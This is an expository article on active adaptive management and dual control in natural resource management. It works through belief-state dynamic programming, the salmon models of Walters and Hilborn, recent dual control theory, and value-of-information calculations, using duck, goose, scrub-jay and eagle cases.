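# Active adaptive management as a decision problem: dual control and the value of information

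## Managing a system while learning how it works

Adaptive management is a way of running a natural resource, such as a fishery, a forest or a game population, in which managers use the results of each decision to inform the next. It suits cases where managers must act before the science is settled. A fishery agency, for example, must announce a catch limit every year whether or not its biologists agree on how the stock responds to fishing. Duck hunting in the United States poses the same problem, and federal regulators have set each year's rules through an adaptive programme since 1995. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* continues the series. In active adaptive management, the manager chooses an action partly to learn from its outcome, and may accept a lower return now to make better decisions later. Control engineers call this dual control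 because each action affects both the system and the controller's knowledge of it.

Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, gave two reasons to doubt that managers can regulate cautiously and wait for research to show how a system works. First, some of the processes that matter most for prediction, such as how the number of young fish changes with the density of spawning parents, show their effects only over large areas or long periods, and few scientists are able to study them. Second, cautious regulation keeps the system near one condition, so nobody can observe how it behaves in others. Walters concluded that people learn what harvest a population can sustain mainly by harvesting it.

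### Three ways of adapting

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguished three ways to manage a system while learning how it works. Under trial and error, early choices are more or less haphazard and later ones repeat whatever gave better results. A passive adaptive manager uses historical data to build a single best model, acts as though it were correct, and revises it as new data arrive. An active adaptive manager considers several rival models and chooses a policy by balancing expected short-term performance against the long-term value of knowing which model, if any, is right.

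Walters and Holling had two objections to the passive approach. It tends to mix up the effects of management with those of the environment, so that even in fisheries with more than fifty years of monitoring, scientists argued over whether fishing or natural change had driven a decline. It can also miss an opportunity, because if the right and wrong models predict the same response to the current policy, data collected under that policy can't tell them apart.

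Walters and Holling used the Florida Everglades as an example. In 1985 water managers there adopted a release plan that imitated natural seasonal flows, on the hypothesis that altered flows had caused a steep decline in wading birds. Walters and Holling pointed to two other explanations. At least one species, the white ibis, might have moved its nesting north to the Carolinas. Alternatively, the birds might have depended on shallow marshes at the edge of the system, which had since been drained for farms and towns and were mostly beyond the plan's reach. If either explanation was correct, the birds would not recover and the monitoring programme would not show why.

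One proposal for a harvest decision is that the parties fill in a table instead of arguing over models. Suppose that keeping the stock at its present size is worth 1.0 whether the best size is the present one or a larger one. Letting the stock grow, as an experiment, is worth 0.5 if the present size is best and 2.0 if a larger size is best. At even odds the experiment is worth 1.25 on average, and it beats keeping the present size as long as the manager thinks the probability that the present size is best is below two-thirds. This arithmetic is easy, but filling in the table is hard because each value for the experiment has to account for noisy data, shifting odds, and the manager eventually changing policy in response. That calculation needs a formal model.

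### One known model

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the present state and action. The state x might be the number of ducks this year, and the action a might be the harvest rate that the regulations aim for. The immediate return R(x,a) is the number of birds that hunters take. The transition probability P(x'|x,a) is the probability that next year's population will be x', given x and a.

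A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, expresses next year's returns in today's terms. In *Complex Decisions Made Simple*, Marescot, Chapron and colleagues relate it to an annual discount rate r by γ = 1/(1 + r). They report that conservation biologists tend to favour γ = 1, which gives future returns the same weight as present ones, while most economists recommend a lower value.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy solves an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

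V(x) = max_a [ R(x,a) + γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a) V(x') ]

Here V(x) is the most a manager can expect to collect from state x onwards. The first term in the brackets is what the action yields now. The second is the average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the manager also acts optimally from there. Because the value of an action depends on the decisions that follow it, the manager can solve the last period first and work backwards, a procedure called stochastic dynamic programming.

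Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, give an example with a nuisance animal whose abundance is either low or high. In the final period, the best return when abundance is high is 7.5. When abundance is low, doing nothing returns 14.5 and altering the habitat returns 12.0, so the manager does nothing. With two periods left and a discount factor γ of 0.9, altering the habitat becomes the better choice at low abundance, because it raises the probability that abundance stays low from 0.3 to 0.8. The total return is then 12.0 + 0.9(0.8 × 14.5 + 0.2 × 7.5), or about 23.8, compared with 14.5 + 0.9(0.3 × 14.5 + 0.7 × 7.5), or about 23.1, for doing nothing.

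Here the manager already gives up some present return to put the animals in a better state for the future. This involves no learning, because the manager knows all the probabilities from the start.

### Several candidate models

Suppose instead that the biologists disagree about P. One group thinks that hunting sharply lowers the ducks' annual survival, and another thinks that it makes little difference. Each hypothesis becomes a candidate model k, with its own transition probabilities P_k(x'|x,a) and, where necessary, its own returns R_k(x,a). The manager gives each model a probability q(k), and these weights add up to one. After taking action a in state x and observing the new state x', the manager revises them by Bayes' rule:

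q'(k) = q(k) P_k(x'|x,a) / Σ_j q(j) P_j(x'|x,a)

A model gains weight if it assigned the observed outcome a higher probability than the weighted average across all the models. If two models start with equal weights and assigned the outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the first model's weight rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. If both had assigned it the same probability, their weights would have stayed at 0.5. In algebraic form, Walters and Holling's second objection is that q' equals q when P_1 and P_2 are the same under the chosen action.

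The set of weights q is the manager's belief state, and the step that makes active adaptive management computable is to treat it as part of the state of the problem. The manager's situation is then the pair (x,q), the ducks together with the current opinion about ducks, and both change from year to year. Williams and Brown (2023), in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis*, give the resulting version of Bellman's equation. With γ for the discount factor, it reads:

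V(x,q) = max_a [ R(x,a,q) + γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a,q) V(x',q') ]

The return and the transition probability are now averages over the models: R(x,a,q) = Σ_k q(k) R_k(x,a), and P(x'|x,a,q) = Σ_k q(k) P_k(x'|x,a). The q' on the right is the belief that Bayes' rule would produce if the manager took action a and then saw x'. For each action, the manager works out in advance how each possible outcome would change the weights and what the better-informed later decisions would be worth.

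R includes only birds, fish or money, so the equation does not reward learning for its own sake. The manager also does not expect the evidence to favour either model, since the average of q' over all possible outcomes is exactly q. An informative action is valuable because it lets the manager fit later actions to whichever model turns out to be right. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, wrote that active and passive management differ in practice in how far their objectives emphasise reducing uncertainty. In the equation, both have the same objective, and they differ in whether the manager anticipates learning from future evidence.

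This foresight makes the problem much larger. A policy for one known model needs an action for every value of x, but with four candidate models it needs an action for every combination of x and three weights (the fourth follows from the other three), so the search grows from one dimension to four. Algorithms for solving such problems are a separate subject.

### What the passive manager leaves out

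Passive adaptive management changes one symbol:

V(x,q) = max_a [ R(x,a,q) + γ Σ_x' P(x'|x,a,q) V(x',q) ]

The future value now depends on q, the belief held today, instead of q'. The passive manager still learns. *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* describes a procedure in which the manager computes a policy holding the weights fixed, acts, observes the response, updates the weights and solves the problem again. But the updating happens outside the optimisation, so the prospect of learning does not influence which action the manager picks.

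An invented example shows what this can cost. A manager has two harvest policies and two candidate models at even odds.

| | Return if model 1 is right | Return if model 2 is right | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Policy B | 120 | 30 | 75 |

Policy A returns 80 under both models, so choosing it gives no evidence about which is right. One trial of policy B shows which model is right, because B returns 120 under model 1 and 30 under model 2. (The example fits the equation if the observed return is counted as part of x'.) A passive manager compares A's return of 80 with B's expected return of 75 and chooses A. The result doesn't change the odds on the models, so the manager makes the same choice the next year. This can continue forever, even if model 1 is right and choosing A forgoes 40 each year.

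The active manager looks one period further ahead. After a trial of B, the manager will use B again if model 1 proved right, which gives 120, or switch to A if model 2 did, which gives 80. Each case has a probability of one half, so the second period is worth 100 on average, and starting with B gives a total of 75 + 100γ. The manager learns nothing from starting with A, so A is again the best second choice and the total is 80 + 80γ. B is the better start when 20γ exceeds 5, or γ exceeds 0.25.

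This threshold is easy to meet, because a γ of 0.25 corresponds to a discount rate of 300 per cent per period. At 2 per cent, a rate that Marescot and colleagues cite for long-term environmental projects, B gives about 173 and A about 158. The passive equation does not favour B at any discount rate, because it assigns a value of 80 to the period after B, as if the manager would ignore the result of the trial. Giving up 5 in the first period for an expected gain of 20γ in the second is an example of probing, which means accepting a lower immediate return for an action that reveals more about the system.

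"Passive" has a second meaning, which can lead to a different choice in this example. Williams and Johnson (2017), in *Frequencies of decision making and monitoring in adaptive resource management*, set out the averaging version above, but note that many authors have in mind a manager who acts on the single best model, as Walters and Holling did. If model 1 has a weight of 51 per cent, the averaging manager values B at 75.9 and stays with A. The best-model manager treats model 1 as true, expects 120 from B, tries it, and learns which model is true without intending to. At 49 per cent, the best-model manager treats model 2 as true and never leaves A. Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, called the distinction between active and passive "key but somewhat ambiguous".

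If the models and starting weights are sound, a passive policy can at best equal the active one, since the active calculation searches over every policy the passive manager could follow. People use the passive form because it is far easier to compute. *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources* (2016) gives this as the reason the passive form predominates in theoretical work on management. The loss from using it may also be small. Williams and Johnson observe that in practice the two forms often produce similar policies and values. The A/B example is designed to make the gap wide, because the manager learns everything at once under the risky policy and nothing under the safe one. When the action that looks best today also helps distinguish between the models, a passive manager gets much of the same information without seeking it.

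### Four kinds of uncertainty

The weights q describe only one of the things that a manager does not know. Williams lists four kinds of uncertainty that affect resource management:

- Structural uncertainty concerns how the system responds to actions, whether in the form of the model or in its parameters.
- Environmental variation is the random play of weather and other outside conditions.
- Partial observability means that the manager sees an estimate of the state, such as a survey count, and never the state itself.
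- Partial controllability is the gap between the action that the manager intends and the one that people carry out, as when a hunting rule aims at one harvest rate and hunters produce another.

Only structural uncertainty has its own variable in the central equation and shrinks as the manager learns. Environmental variation is included in each P_k as fixed probabilities, so a manager who knew the right model for certain would still face wet years and dry ones. This variation slows learning because a poor year for ducks may reflect either drought or overhunting, and both models will then give the outcome a reasonable probability.

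Imperfect control can be included in the same way. In Williams and Brown's duck example, the random effect of hunting regulations is one source of randomness in next year's population, so P accounts for it. This works if the manager knows roughly how actual harvests differ from intended ones. A manager who records the intended harvest as the actual one will use the wrong a in Bayes' rule, and may attribute the effects of hunting to the ducks' biology.

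The equation does not account for imperfect observation, since both V and Bayes' rule treat x and x' as known exactly. Removing that assumption requires a second set of probabilities, over the states themselves, and turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Williams and Brown illustrate the danger of ignoring observation error with the Argentine hake fishery, where harvest rules that treated survey estimates as exact led to severe overfishing and collapse.

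The decision problem represents even structural uncertainty only through its list of candidate models. Bayes' rule moves weight towards whichever listed model best predicts the data, but if none of them is right, the best predictor may still lead to poor harvest decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) demonstrates this with a simulated fishery. The manager began with 99 per cent of the weight on the model that gave the best harvest decisions. A single round of updating moved nearly all the weight to a rival model, and both harvests and fish stocks ended up lower than if the manager had never updated. Expanding the list to 42 models helped only slightly.

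## The salmon models of Walters and Hilborn

Fisheries scientists took the idea of treating beliefs as part of the state from control engineers, who had faced the same problem when running machines they only partly understood. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum set it out in a series of four papers. The first, *Dual control theory. I* (1960), introduced the term dual control, and the second, *Dual control theory. II* (1960), derived the optimal control algorithm in general form.

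### Certainty equivalence, caution and probing

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) describes certainty equivalence as the simplest and most widely used policy for such problems. The controller replaces the unknown quantity with its current estimate and acts as if the estimate were correct. This is optimal in one standard problem, where the system is linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise is Gaussian, and the controller knows the system's parameters but sees its state only through noisy measurements.

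Outside that case, Jacobs and Patchell (1972), in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, concluded that the control law may need two extra terms, caution and probing. Caution makes the action safer than the estimate alone would suggest, because the response is uncertain. For example, a cautious harvest manager takes fewer fish in case the stock is weaker than it looks. Probing can raise or lower the catch, depending on which stock level would be more informative. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1975), in *Value of information in the control of stochastic systems*, derived explicit expressions for both terms by approximating the dynamic programming equation.

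Bar-Shalom and Tse also stated a theorem that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the controller's actions have no effect on the uncertainty of its later estimates. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts the theorem and a later correction by Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel, who found a system in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though actions do affect the uncertainty. The "if" half of the theorem still holds, so in these systems a controller that can't influence what it will know has no reason to probe. Wang and colleagues found the same in a simple model, where the incentive to explore came entirely from the effect of actions on later knowledge.

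Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, applied this thinking to salmon. The work began as a report for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, and a journal published it in 1976. They complained that fishery scientists were practising certainty equivalence without discussing it, and that this could hold a fishery at a suboptimal equilibrium that did not produce the data needed to find the best one.

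According to Walters and Hilborn, most fisheries had avoided this trap by luck, because a period of uncontrolled growth and obvious overfishing had left records from a wide range of stock sizes. But those records lose their value as habitats change and fishing selects for different fish.

### Recruitment as a regression

Adult salmon return to their home river to breed, and the fishery catches them on the way. The fish that get through are the spawners, and managers call their number the escapement. The adults that return from that spawning are the recruits. Walters and Hilborn used a standard model of the link between the two, the Ricker curve:

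ln(recruits / S) = α − βS + v

Here S is the number of spawners. The parameter α measures productivity when spawners are few, β measures how quickly crowding reduces it, and v is random environmental variation with mean zero and variance σ². The left-hand side follows a straight line when plotted against S, so a manager can estimate α and β by ordinary regression, with each generation of salmon adding one data point.

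If the manager knew α and β, the best policy would be to let a fixed number of fish spawn each year and catch the rest, or catch nothing if the run is smaller than that number. But the manager has only estimates from the regression, which also gives a covariance matrix P containing the variances of the two estimates and their covariance. If the noise is normal and independent from year to year, the two estimates and P contain all the information in the data about α and β, so they replace the weights q in the belief-state equation.

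Both can be updated one observation at a time. Let m be the pair of estimates, z the pair (1, −S), and y the observed value of ln(recruits / S). The update is then:

m' = m + P z (y − zᵀm) / (σ² + zᵀP z)

P' = P − P z zᵀP / (σ² + zᵀP z)

The first line moves the estimates in proportion to the prediction error, y − zᵀm. The second line does not contain y, so the fall in P depends on the number of spawners and the existing uncertainty, not on how many fish later return. A manager can therefore work out before the season how much each possible escapement would reduce the uncertainty, though not which way the estimates will move. Since the catch determines the escapement, every harvest decision also sets the number of spawners for the next data point in the regression.

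Unless the manager adjusts it, P shrinks towards zero and new data stop changing the estimates. Walters and Hilborn offered two remedies for a river that might itself be changing. The manager can discount older observations, for example by giving each one 90 per cent of the weight of the next, or add a little variance to P at every step.

### Fitting the problem into a computer

To value a catch, the manager subtracts it from the run to get S and predicts the next run. The manager then considers a range of deviations from that prediction. Their variance, σ² + zᵀP z, reflects both environmental variation and uncertainty about the parameters. Each deviation leads to a different next run and a different pair of estimates, from which the manager must decide again. Stochastic dynamic programming limits the branching, but the calculation is still very large.

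Six numbers describe the manager's situation: the size of the run, the two estimates, and the three distinct entries of P. If each number can take only ten values, there are a million possible situations. Testing ten catch levels and ten random outcomes for each situation takes about 10⁸ evaluations per time step. A model with three parameters would need ten numbers instead of six, raising the count to about 10¹², which Walters and Hilborn judged too large for the best computers of the day.

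They solved two smaller problems instead, treating one parameter as known in each. That left three numbers to track (the run, one estimate and its variance) and made the calculation a thousand times smaller. Each solution covered about 20 generations and took about five hours on a PDP-11/45 minicomputer. At that rate, the full two-parameter problem would have taken about seven months for a single choice of noise level and discount rate. They checked that finer grids and more generations did not change the answers.

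### When a heavy harvest pays

The first problem represents a new fishery on a stock near its natural size. The manager knows that size but not the productivity α. If S is measured as a fraction of the unfished stock, the regression variable becomes 1 − S, and the variance of the estimate follows this rule:

1/P' = 1/P + (1 − S)²/σ²

Observing a stock near its unfished size gives almost no information about α, because recruits roughly replace spawners whatever the productivity. With a noise variance of 0.5 and an initial P of 4.0, leaving 90 per cent of the unfished stock to spawn reduces P only to 3.7, while leaving 20 per cent reduces it to about 0.65. Walters and Hilborn therefore expected the optimal policy to be heavy fishing whenever α was uncertain.

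The best strategy included heavy experimental harvests only when the estimate of α was already high. When the estimate was low and the stock large, the best strategy was to avoid them. The calculation accounts for the risk that fishing the stock down will show α to be small, in which case the manager must close the fishery while the stock recovers. A productive stock recovers quickly, so the same experiment sacrifices less catch. In this new fishery, caution and probing call for different harvests, and the best strategy is usually the cautious one. MacRae (1972), in *Linear Decision with Experimentation*, had reported a similar paradox in economics, where taking learning into account could lead the optimal policy to experiment less.

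Interest in experiments was also weak because the best harvest rate hardly changed with the value of α over much of the range. Walters and Hilborn pointed out that a strategy that barely depends on a parameter should not depend much on uncertainty about it either. Knowing α more exactly is worth little if the manager would set nearly the same harvest anyway.

The second problem represents an old fishery that has kept spawning stocks low for many years. Walters and Hilborn thought this described many Pacific salmon fisheries. Here α is well known and β is not. The regression variable is −S, so the gain in 1/P is S²/σ², and doubling the spawners makes it four times as large. Learning now requires catching fewer fish. The optimal policy called for reducing the catch to learn only when uncertainty about β was intermediate. There is little to learn when uncertainty is low, and one possible explanation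 for the result at very high uncertainty is that even an ordinary escapement reduces P sharply, so the manager need not give up catch for a larger one.

Walters and Hilborn drew a general rule from the two problems: harvests should be lower than the best-fitting curve implies, unless that curve indicates a very productive stock. The rule is less exact than the results it is based on, because extra restraint in the old fishery was worthwhile only over part of the range.

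### The Fraser River sockeye

The analysis so far assumed that the Ricker curve was right, but Walters and Hilborn then considered a case where the shape of the curve was in doubt. Several populations of sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia produce a very large run every fourth year and smaller "off-cycle" runs in the other years. Managers were letting about 1 million fish spawn in the off-cycle years, apparently because they believed that more spawners would crowd the spawning grounds and reduce the next run.

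The records from 1939 to 1973 fitted that belief and its opposite about equally well. A Ricker curve with α = 1.9 and β = 0.44 predicts that recruitment will decline once spawners exceed about 2 million. A Beverton–Holt curve fitted to the same data levels off without falling. At 1 million spawners, the Ricker curve predicts 4.3 million recruits and the Beverton–Holt curve predicts 4.4 million. At 3 million spawners, they predict 5.4 and 7.0 million. Another decade of the existing policy would have added data in the range where the curves nearly agree.

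Walters and Hilborn also had historical reasons to doubt the crowding theory. Off-cycle years had supported catches of around 4 million fish before landslides at Hell's Gate damaged the runs early in the twentieth century. Severe crowding should also have reduced the huge cycle-year runs in the fishery's early days, but there was no sign that it had.

A full dynamic programme would have had to track the probability of each curve as well as the estimates and covariances within each, which was not feasible. Walters and Hilborn instead used a table to compare plans under each curve. Each plan fixes an escapement for a set number of years, long enough to show which curve is right, and then switches to the best escapement for that curve. For each combination of plan and curve, they simulated future catches under random environmental variation and averaged the discounted totals.

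The lengths of the experiments came from a simulation game between the two authors. One played the manager and chose an escapement. The other secretly chose a curve and ran the simulated fishery forward until the manager could confidently identify it. This took 15 years at an escapement of 1.5 million, five years at 2.0 million, and three years at 3.0 million. The values below are in millions of fish and use a discount rate of 4 per cent per generation, or about 1 per cent a year. The last column gives the average for a manager who puts a probability of 0.7 on the Ricker curve.

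| Spawners allowed | Ricker curve right | Beverton–Holt curve right | Average at 0.7 on Ricker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million indefinitely (no experiment) | 77.2 | 92.4 | 81.8 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 | 86.9 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 | 86.1 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 | 83.4 |

The manager can rule out two of the four plans without knowing how likely each curve is. Allowing 1.5 million spawners beats the existing policy under both curves, and allowing 2.0 million beats 3.0 million under both. That leaves a slow experiment that gives up little catch and a faster one that gives up more if the Ricker curve is right. The better choice switches from one to the other when the probability of the Ricker curve is 2.7/5.1, or 0.53, where their average catches are equal. Walters and Hilborn printed 0.4, both in their working paper of September 1975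 and in the November report, which has the same catch figures. The gap is too large to be rounding, but they found the value graphically, which may explain it. The difference matters little, since the two plans' average catches are within 0.7 million fish of each other at any probability between 0.4 and 0.53.

The discount rate matters more, because a manager who discounts the future heavily has less to gain from learning early which curve is right. At 1 per cent per generation, the 2.0 million plan was best unless the probability of the Ricker curve exceeded 0.6. Above 20 per cent per generation (roughly 5 per cent a year for a fish with a four-year life cycle), the 1.5 million plan was best unless that probability fell below 0.2.

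The results also depend on how the game is set up. Walters and Hilborn warned that a manager who overestimates how long an experiment must run will reject good experiments, while an overconfident manager will give up catch and learn nothing. They had first guessed that an experiment with an escapement between the two optima would take at least 20 years. The table also assumes that every experiment ends with the right answer, whereas under the belief-state equation the odds would shift gradually and the manager could change course before the end.

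Most of the improvement over the existing policy's 81.8 in the table comes from abandoning a poor policy rather than from probing. The existing policy was not optimal under either curve. Ignoring random variation, the fitted Ricker curve gives its largest sustained catch at about 1.6 million spawners. A passive manager who fully believed in that curve would have raised the escapement to about that level, and would have learned about the other curve along the way. The choice between 1.5 and 2.0 million spawners does involve a sacrifice for faster learning, but it changes the expected total by at most 2.7 million fish, whatever the odds on the two curves.

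These models assumed that managers could count the stock exactly and control the fleet. Walters and Hilborn sketched how to relax the second assumption by limiting how far the harvest rate can change from one year to the next. Last year's harvest rate then becomes part of the state. If boats can still make money when fish are scarce and regulators can make only small cuts each year, the stock may never reach its best size, and an experiment that requires a sharp cut in fishing may be impossible.

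### Dual control in 2025 and 2026

Computation remains an obstacle, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general. It also notes that in some linear systems, running a nearly optimal controller does not produce enough information to work out the optimal one, which is a version of the trap that worried Walters and Hilborn. Much current theory therefore deals with special cases.

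Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, analyse a dual control problem very close to the salmon regression. In its simplest form, a controller chooses an input u and observes u multiplied by an unknown number θ, plus noise. The state is the mean m and variance P of the controller's belief about θ, and P shrinks by the formula Walters and Hilborn used, with u in place of the spawner term. For a version in which the noise takes only countably many values, Wang and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists and that the usual iterative calculation converges to the optimal cost.

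In their numerical example, each period costs (u − m)² + m² + 2P, and the discount factor is 0.5. Certainty equivalence sets u equal to m, which makes the first term zero. But if m is 0, so is u, and the controller observes only noise and learns nothing, however large P is. Suppose that P is 3 and the noise variance is 1. An input of 1 costs 1 immediately and cuts P to 0.75. The expected value of m² + 2P is then 3.75 instead of 6 in every later period, and the discounted savings total 2.25, even if the controller learns nothing more. The computed optimal policy departs from certainty equivalence in just these conditions, when m is near zero and P is large.

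For the new salmon fishery the pattern was the reverse, and probing was worthwhile only when the estimate was high. The difference is that this newer problem has no fish stock. An input affects the current cost and the controller's knowledge, and only the knowledge carries over to the next period. In the fishery, a heavy harvest also leaves fewer fish to breed.

The potential benefit of probing also depends on how informative the observations are. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) compares controllers for linear systems in which the action affects what the controller can observe. Using the observations brings only a bounded gain over ignoring them under some conditions, but a linearly growing gain under others. Certainty equivalence captures the linear gain in some cases, but in others only active probing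 does.

*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) uses no prior odds and designs the controller for the worst case within known limits. In the Fraser table, a worst-case rule would choose 1.5 million spawners, since 77.8 is the highest of the four minimum values. The paper exactly solves a problem in which it is unknown which of two opposite directions the controller's input will push the system. The controller acts on its best estimate once the evidence for that estimate reaches a threshold. The threshold is twice the square of how far the system would be from its target one step later without any input. Below it, the controller adds a random component to its input, which produces information without committing fully to a direction that may be wrong.

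*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) extended the approach to a wider set of single-input systems. The controller again randomises its input while its data are insufficient, then acts on its estimates. In one simulation, an unstable system started in a region where it was not yet drifting away. The controller did nothing for the first three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. At the fourth step, it randomised its input once and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

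## What information is worth and when experimenting pays

Before paying for a study or an experiment, a manager can calculate how much the result is likely to improve the decision. Williams and Johnson (2018), in *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems*, trace the name for this quantity, the value of information, to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961. They distinguish three measures:

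- The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding.
- The expected value of partial information is the expected gain from removing one source of uncertainty and leaving the others.
- The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular imperfect study or survey.

### A single decision

In the A/B example, policy A returns 80 under both models, while policy B returns 120 under model 1 and 30 under model 2. If the models are equally likely, the best choice is A, with an expected return of 80. A manager who knew the right model would choose B under model 1 and A under model 2, for an average of 100. The EVPI is therefore 100 − 80, or 20. No study of the two models can be worth more than that, so the manager can turn down any study that costs more than 20 without looking at its design.

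Now suppose that a survey identifies the right model 80 per cent of the time. If it points to model 1, the expected return from B rises to 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 30, or 102, and the manager switches to B. If it points to model 2, the manager stays with A. The two results are equally likely, so the decision is worth 91 on average and the EVSI is 11. A survey that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because the manager would choose A whatever it found. Even if it pointed to model 1, B's expected return would be only 79.5, compared with 80 from A.

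To illustrate partial information, the example needs a second unknown. Suppose that habitat quality is equally likely to add 10 to B's return or subtract 10 from it. Learning which model is right is still worth 20. Learning both the model and the habitat quality is worth no more, because habitat never affects the best choice once the manager knows the model. Learning only the habitat quality is worth 2.5, since good habitat raises B's expected return to 85, just above A's. The two separate values add up to 22.5, more than the EVPI, so a manager who values studies separately and adds up the results can overspend.

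### Repeated decisions

Williams, Eaton and Breininger (2011), in *Adaptive resource management and the value of information*, extended these measures to decisions that managers make repeatedly on a changing system. Williams and Johnson (2015), in *Value of information in natural resource management*, developed them further. In the notation of the belief-state equation:

EVPI(x,q) = Σ_k q(k) V_k(x) − V(x,q)

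V_k(x) is the value of managing optimally from state x when the manager knows that model k is right. V(x,q) is the value of the best active policy under current beliefs q, and it already includes the benefit of what the manager will learn while managing. The EVPI is the expected gain over V(x,q) from learning immediately which model is right.

Analysts often substitute the passive value for V(x,q). The passive value is usually lower, so subtracting it makes the EVPI too high. In the two-period A/B problem, at a discount rate of 2 per cent, a manager who knows the right model from the start expects about 198 and an active manager about 173, so the EVPI is 25. The passive equation gives about 158, which would put the EVPI at nearly 40. The manager could gain the extra 15 by trying B, without paying for a study. Williams and Johnson expect the bias to be small in most real cases.

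Their 2018 paper adds studies made outside the management programme, such as research on a neighbouring reserve. If z is the study's result and q'_z is the belief after seeing it, then:

EVSI(x,q) = Σ_z P(z|q) V(x,q'_z) − V(x,q)

To calculate the value of a study, the manager works out the best policy for each possible result, averages their values, and subtracts the value of managing without the study. Both terms include learning from management itself, so a study has little value if routine management would soon supply the same evidence.

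Williams and Johnson applied this to the Florida scrub-jay, a threatened bird that needs scrub of a certain height, which managers maintain by burning. In one model, intensive burns restore the scrub better than routine burns, and in the other they only cost more. Removing this uncertainty would always raise the expected value by less than 1 per cent. Watching a single intensive burn elsewhere was worth much less, because the models' predictions overlap so much that one burn can hardly distinguish them. Monitoring the scrub every year instead of every two years also brought very little benefit, probably because the scrub changes slowly.

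### The pink-footed goose

Pink-footed geese that breed in Svalbard spend the winter in Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium, where their growing numbers cause conflict with farmers. Johnson, Jensen and colleagues calculated harvest policies for this population in *Uncertainty, robustness, and the value of information* (2014). Their objective rewarded harvest, but gave it less value the further the population was from a target of 60,000 birds. They combined three models of survival with three of reproduction to make nine candidate models, which differed in whether crowding and spring temperatures affect the birds.

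With equal weights on the nine models, the EVPI was only 3.0 per cent of the objective value. Resolving uncertainty about survival alone was worth 2.2 per cent, and resolving uncertainty about reproduction alone was worth 0.1 per cent. Resolving reproduction after survival would add the remaining 0.8 percentage points, so knowledge about reproduction is worth more to a manager who already understands survival. The calculation used the passive value, so the true EVPI is, if anything, below 3.0 per cent.

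These are averages over many population sizes. Williams and Johnson used the same results to map the EVPI for particular states. It was lowest for small populations, where light harvests are optimal under all nine models, and highest near the target of 60,000, where the optimal harvest depends most on the model.

Johnson and colleagues also compared perfect information with a maxi-min policy, which maximizes the worst expected result across the models. Perfect information was worth 6.2 per cent against that policy. A manager could get about half of this gain without new information by switching from the maxi-min policy to the one that weights all nine models equally.

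They took the low EVPI to suggest that a fixed policy could do nearly as well as an adaptive one. They also said the EVPI might be low because their nine models were too narrow to represent the important uncertainties. They defended their choice of models on the grounds that density dependence must be central to any sustainable harvest policy, and that they had included models in which survival or reproduction varies at random. But the EVPI formula averages only over the listed models, so it leaves out the value of discovering a missing one.

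A low EVPI also does not mean that managers can stop counting geese. Each of these policies sets the harvest according to the current population, and Johnson and colleagues suspected that much of the policies' value came from this. Williams and Johnson point out that EVPI measures the gain from knowing more than the existing programme will reveal, not the loss from ending the programme.

### Why active and passive policies often agree

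Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* that value-of-information studies frequently find that more data would not improve management much. Moore and McCarthy (2010) described a related puzzle in *On Valuing Information in Adaptive-Management Models*. In many published problems, the best active and passive policies are very similar, which implies that managers facing uncertainty should put little effort into designing experiments.

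Moore and McCarthy considered two explanations. One is that the models usually count the benefits of learning only at the site under study, although managers often use local results elsewhere. In the A/B example, if managers of ten similar sites use the result of one trial of B, the expected gain rises from 20γ to 200γ while the loss from the trial stays at 5, so the trial is worthwhile at any γ above 0.025 instead of 0.25.

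The other explanation is that most objectives are to maximise an expected value, regardless of the variance of the estimate. Including the variance in the objective may give learning more weight, but this is a weaker argument for experimenting because it changes what the manager wants.

They tested both ideas on a choice between two ways of replanting vegetation along Merri Creek in Melbourne. How far active and passive policies differed depended on the choice of objective and on the value given to knowledge at the end of the programme. Paying for monitoring was optimal only when the two options had similar expected benefits and the gain from learning about them was large.

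A third explanation is that the programme may be collecting the wrong data. Fackler, Pacifici and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Use of Information in Adaptive Management*, studied 25 potential golden eagle nesting sites in Denali National Park, Alaska, where managers can keep hikers away from occupied nests. In one version of the problem, a protected nest raises young successfully with a known probability of 0.454. An unprotected nest has the same probability if hikers do no harm, but 0.313 if they disturb the birds strongly.

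Adaptive programmes usually update their models from changes in the system state, which here is the number of occupied nests. But eagles reoccupy a nest with probability 0.957 after a successful season and 0.943 after a failed one, so an unprotected nest is occupied the next year with probability of about 0.949 if hikers do no harm and 0.947 if they do a lot of harm. With occupancy data alone, active and passive policies were almost identical, and simulated managers learned practically nothing about the effect of hikers in 100 years.

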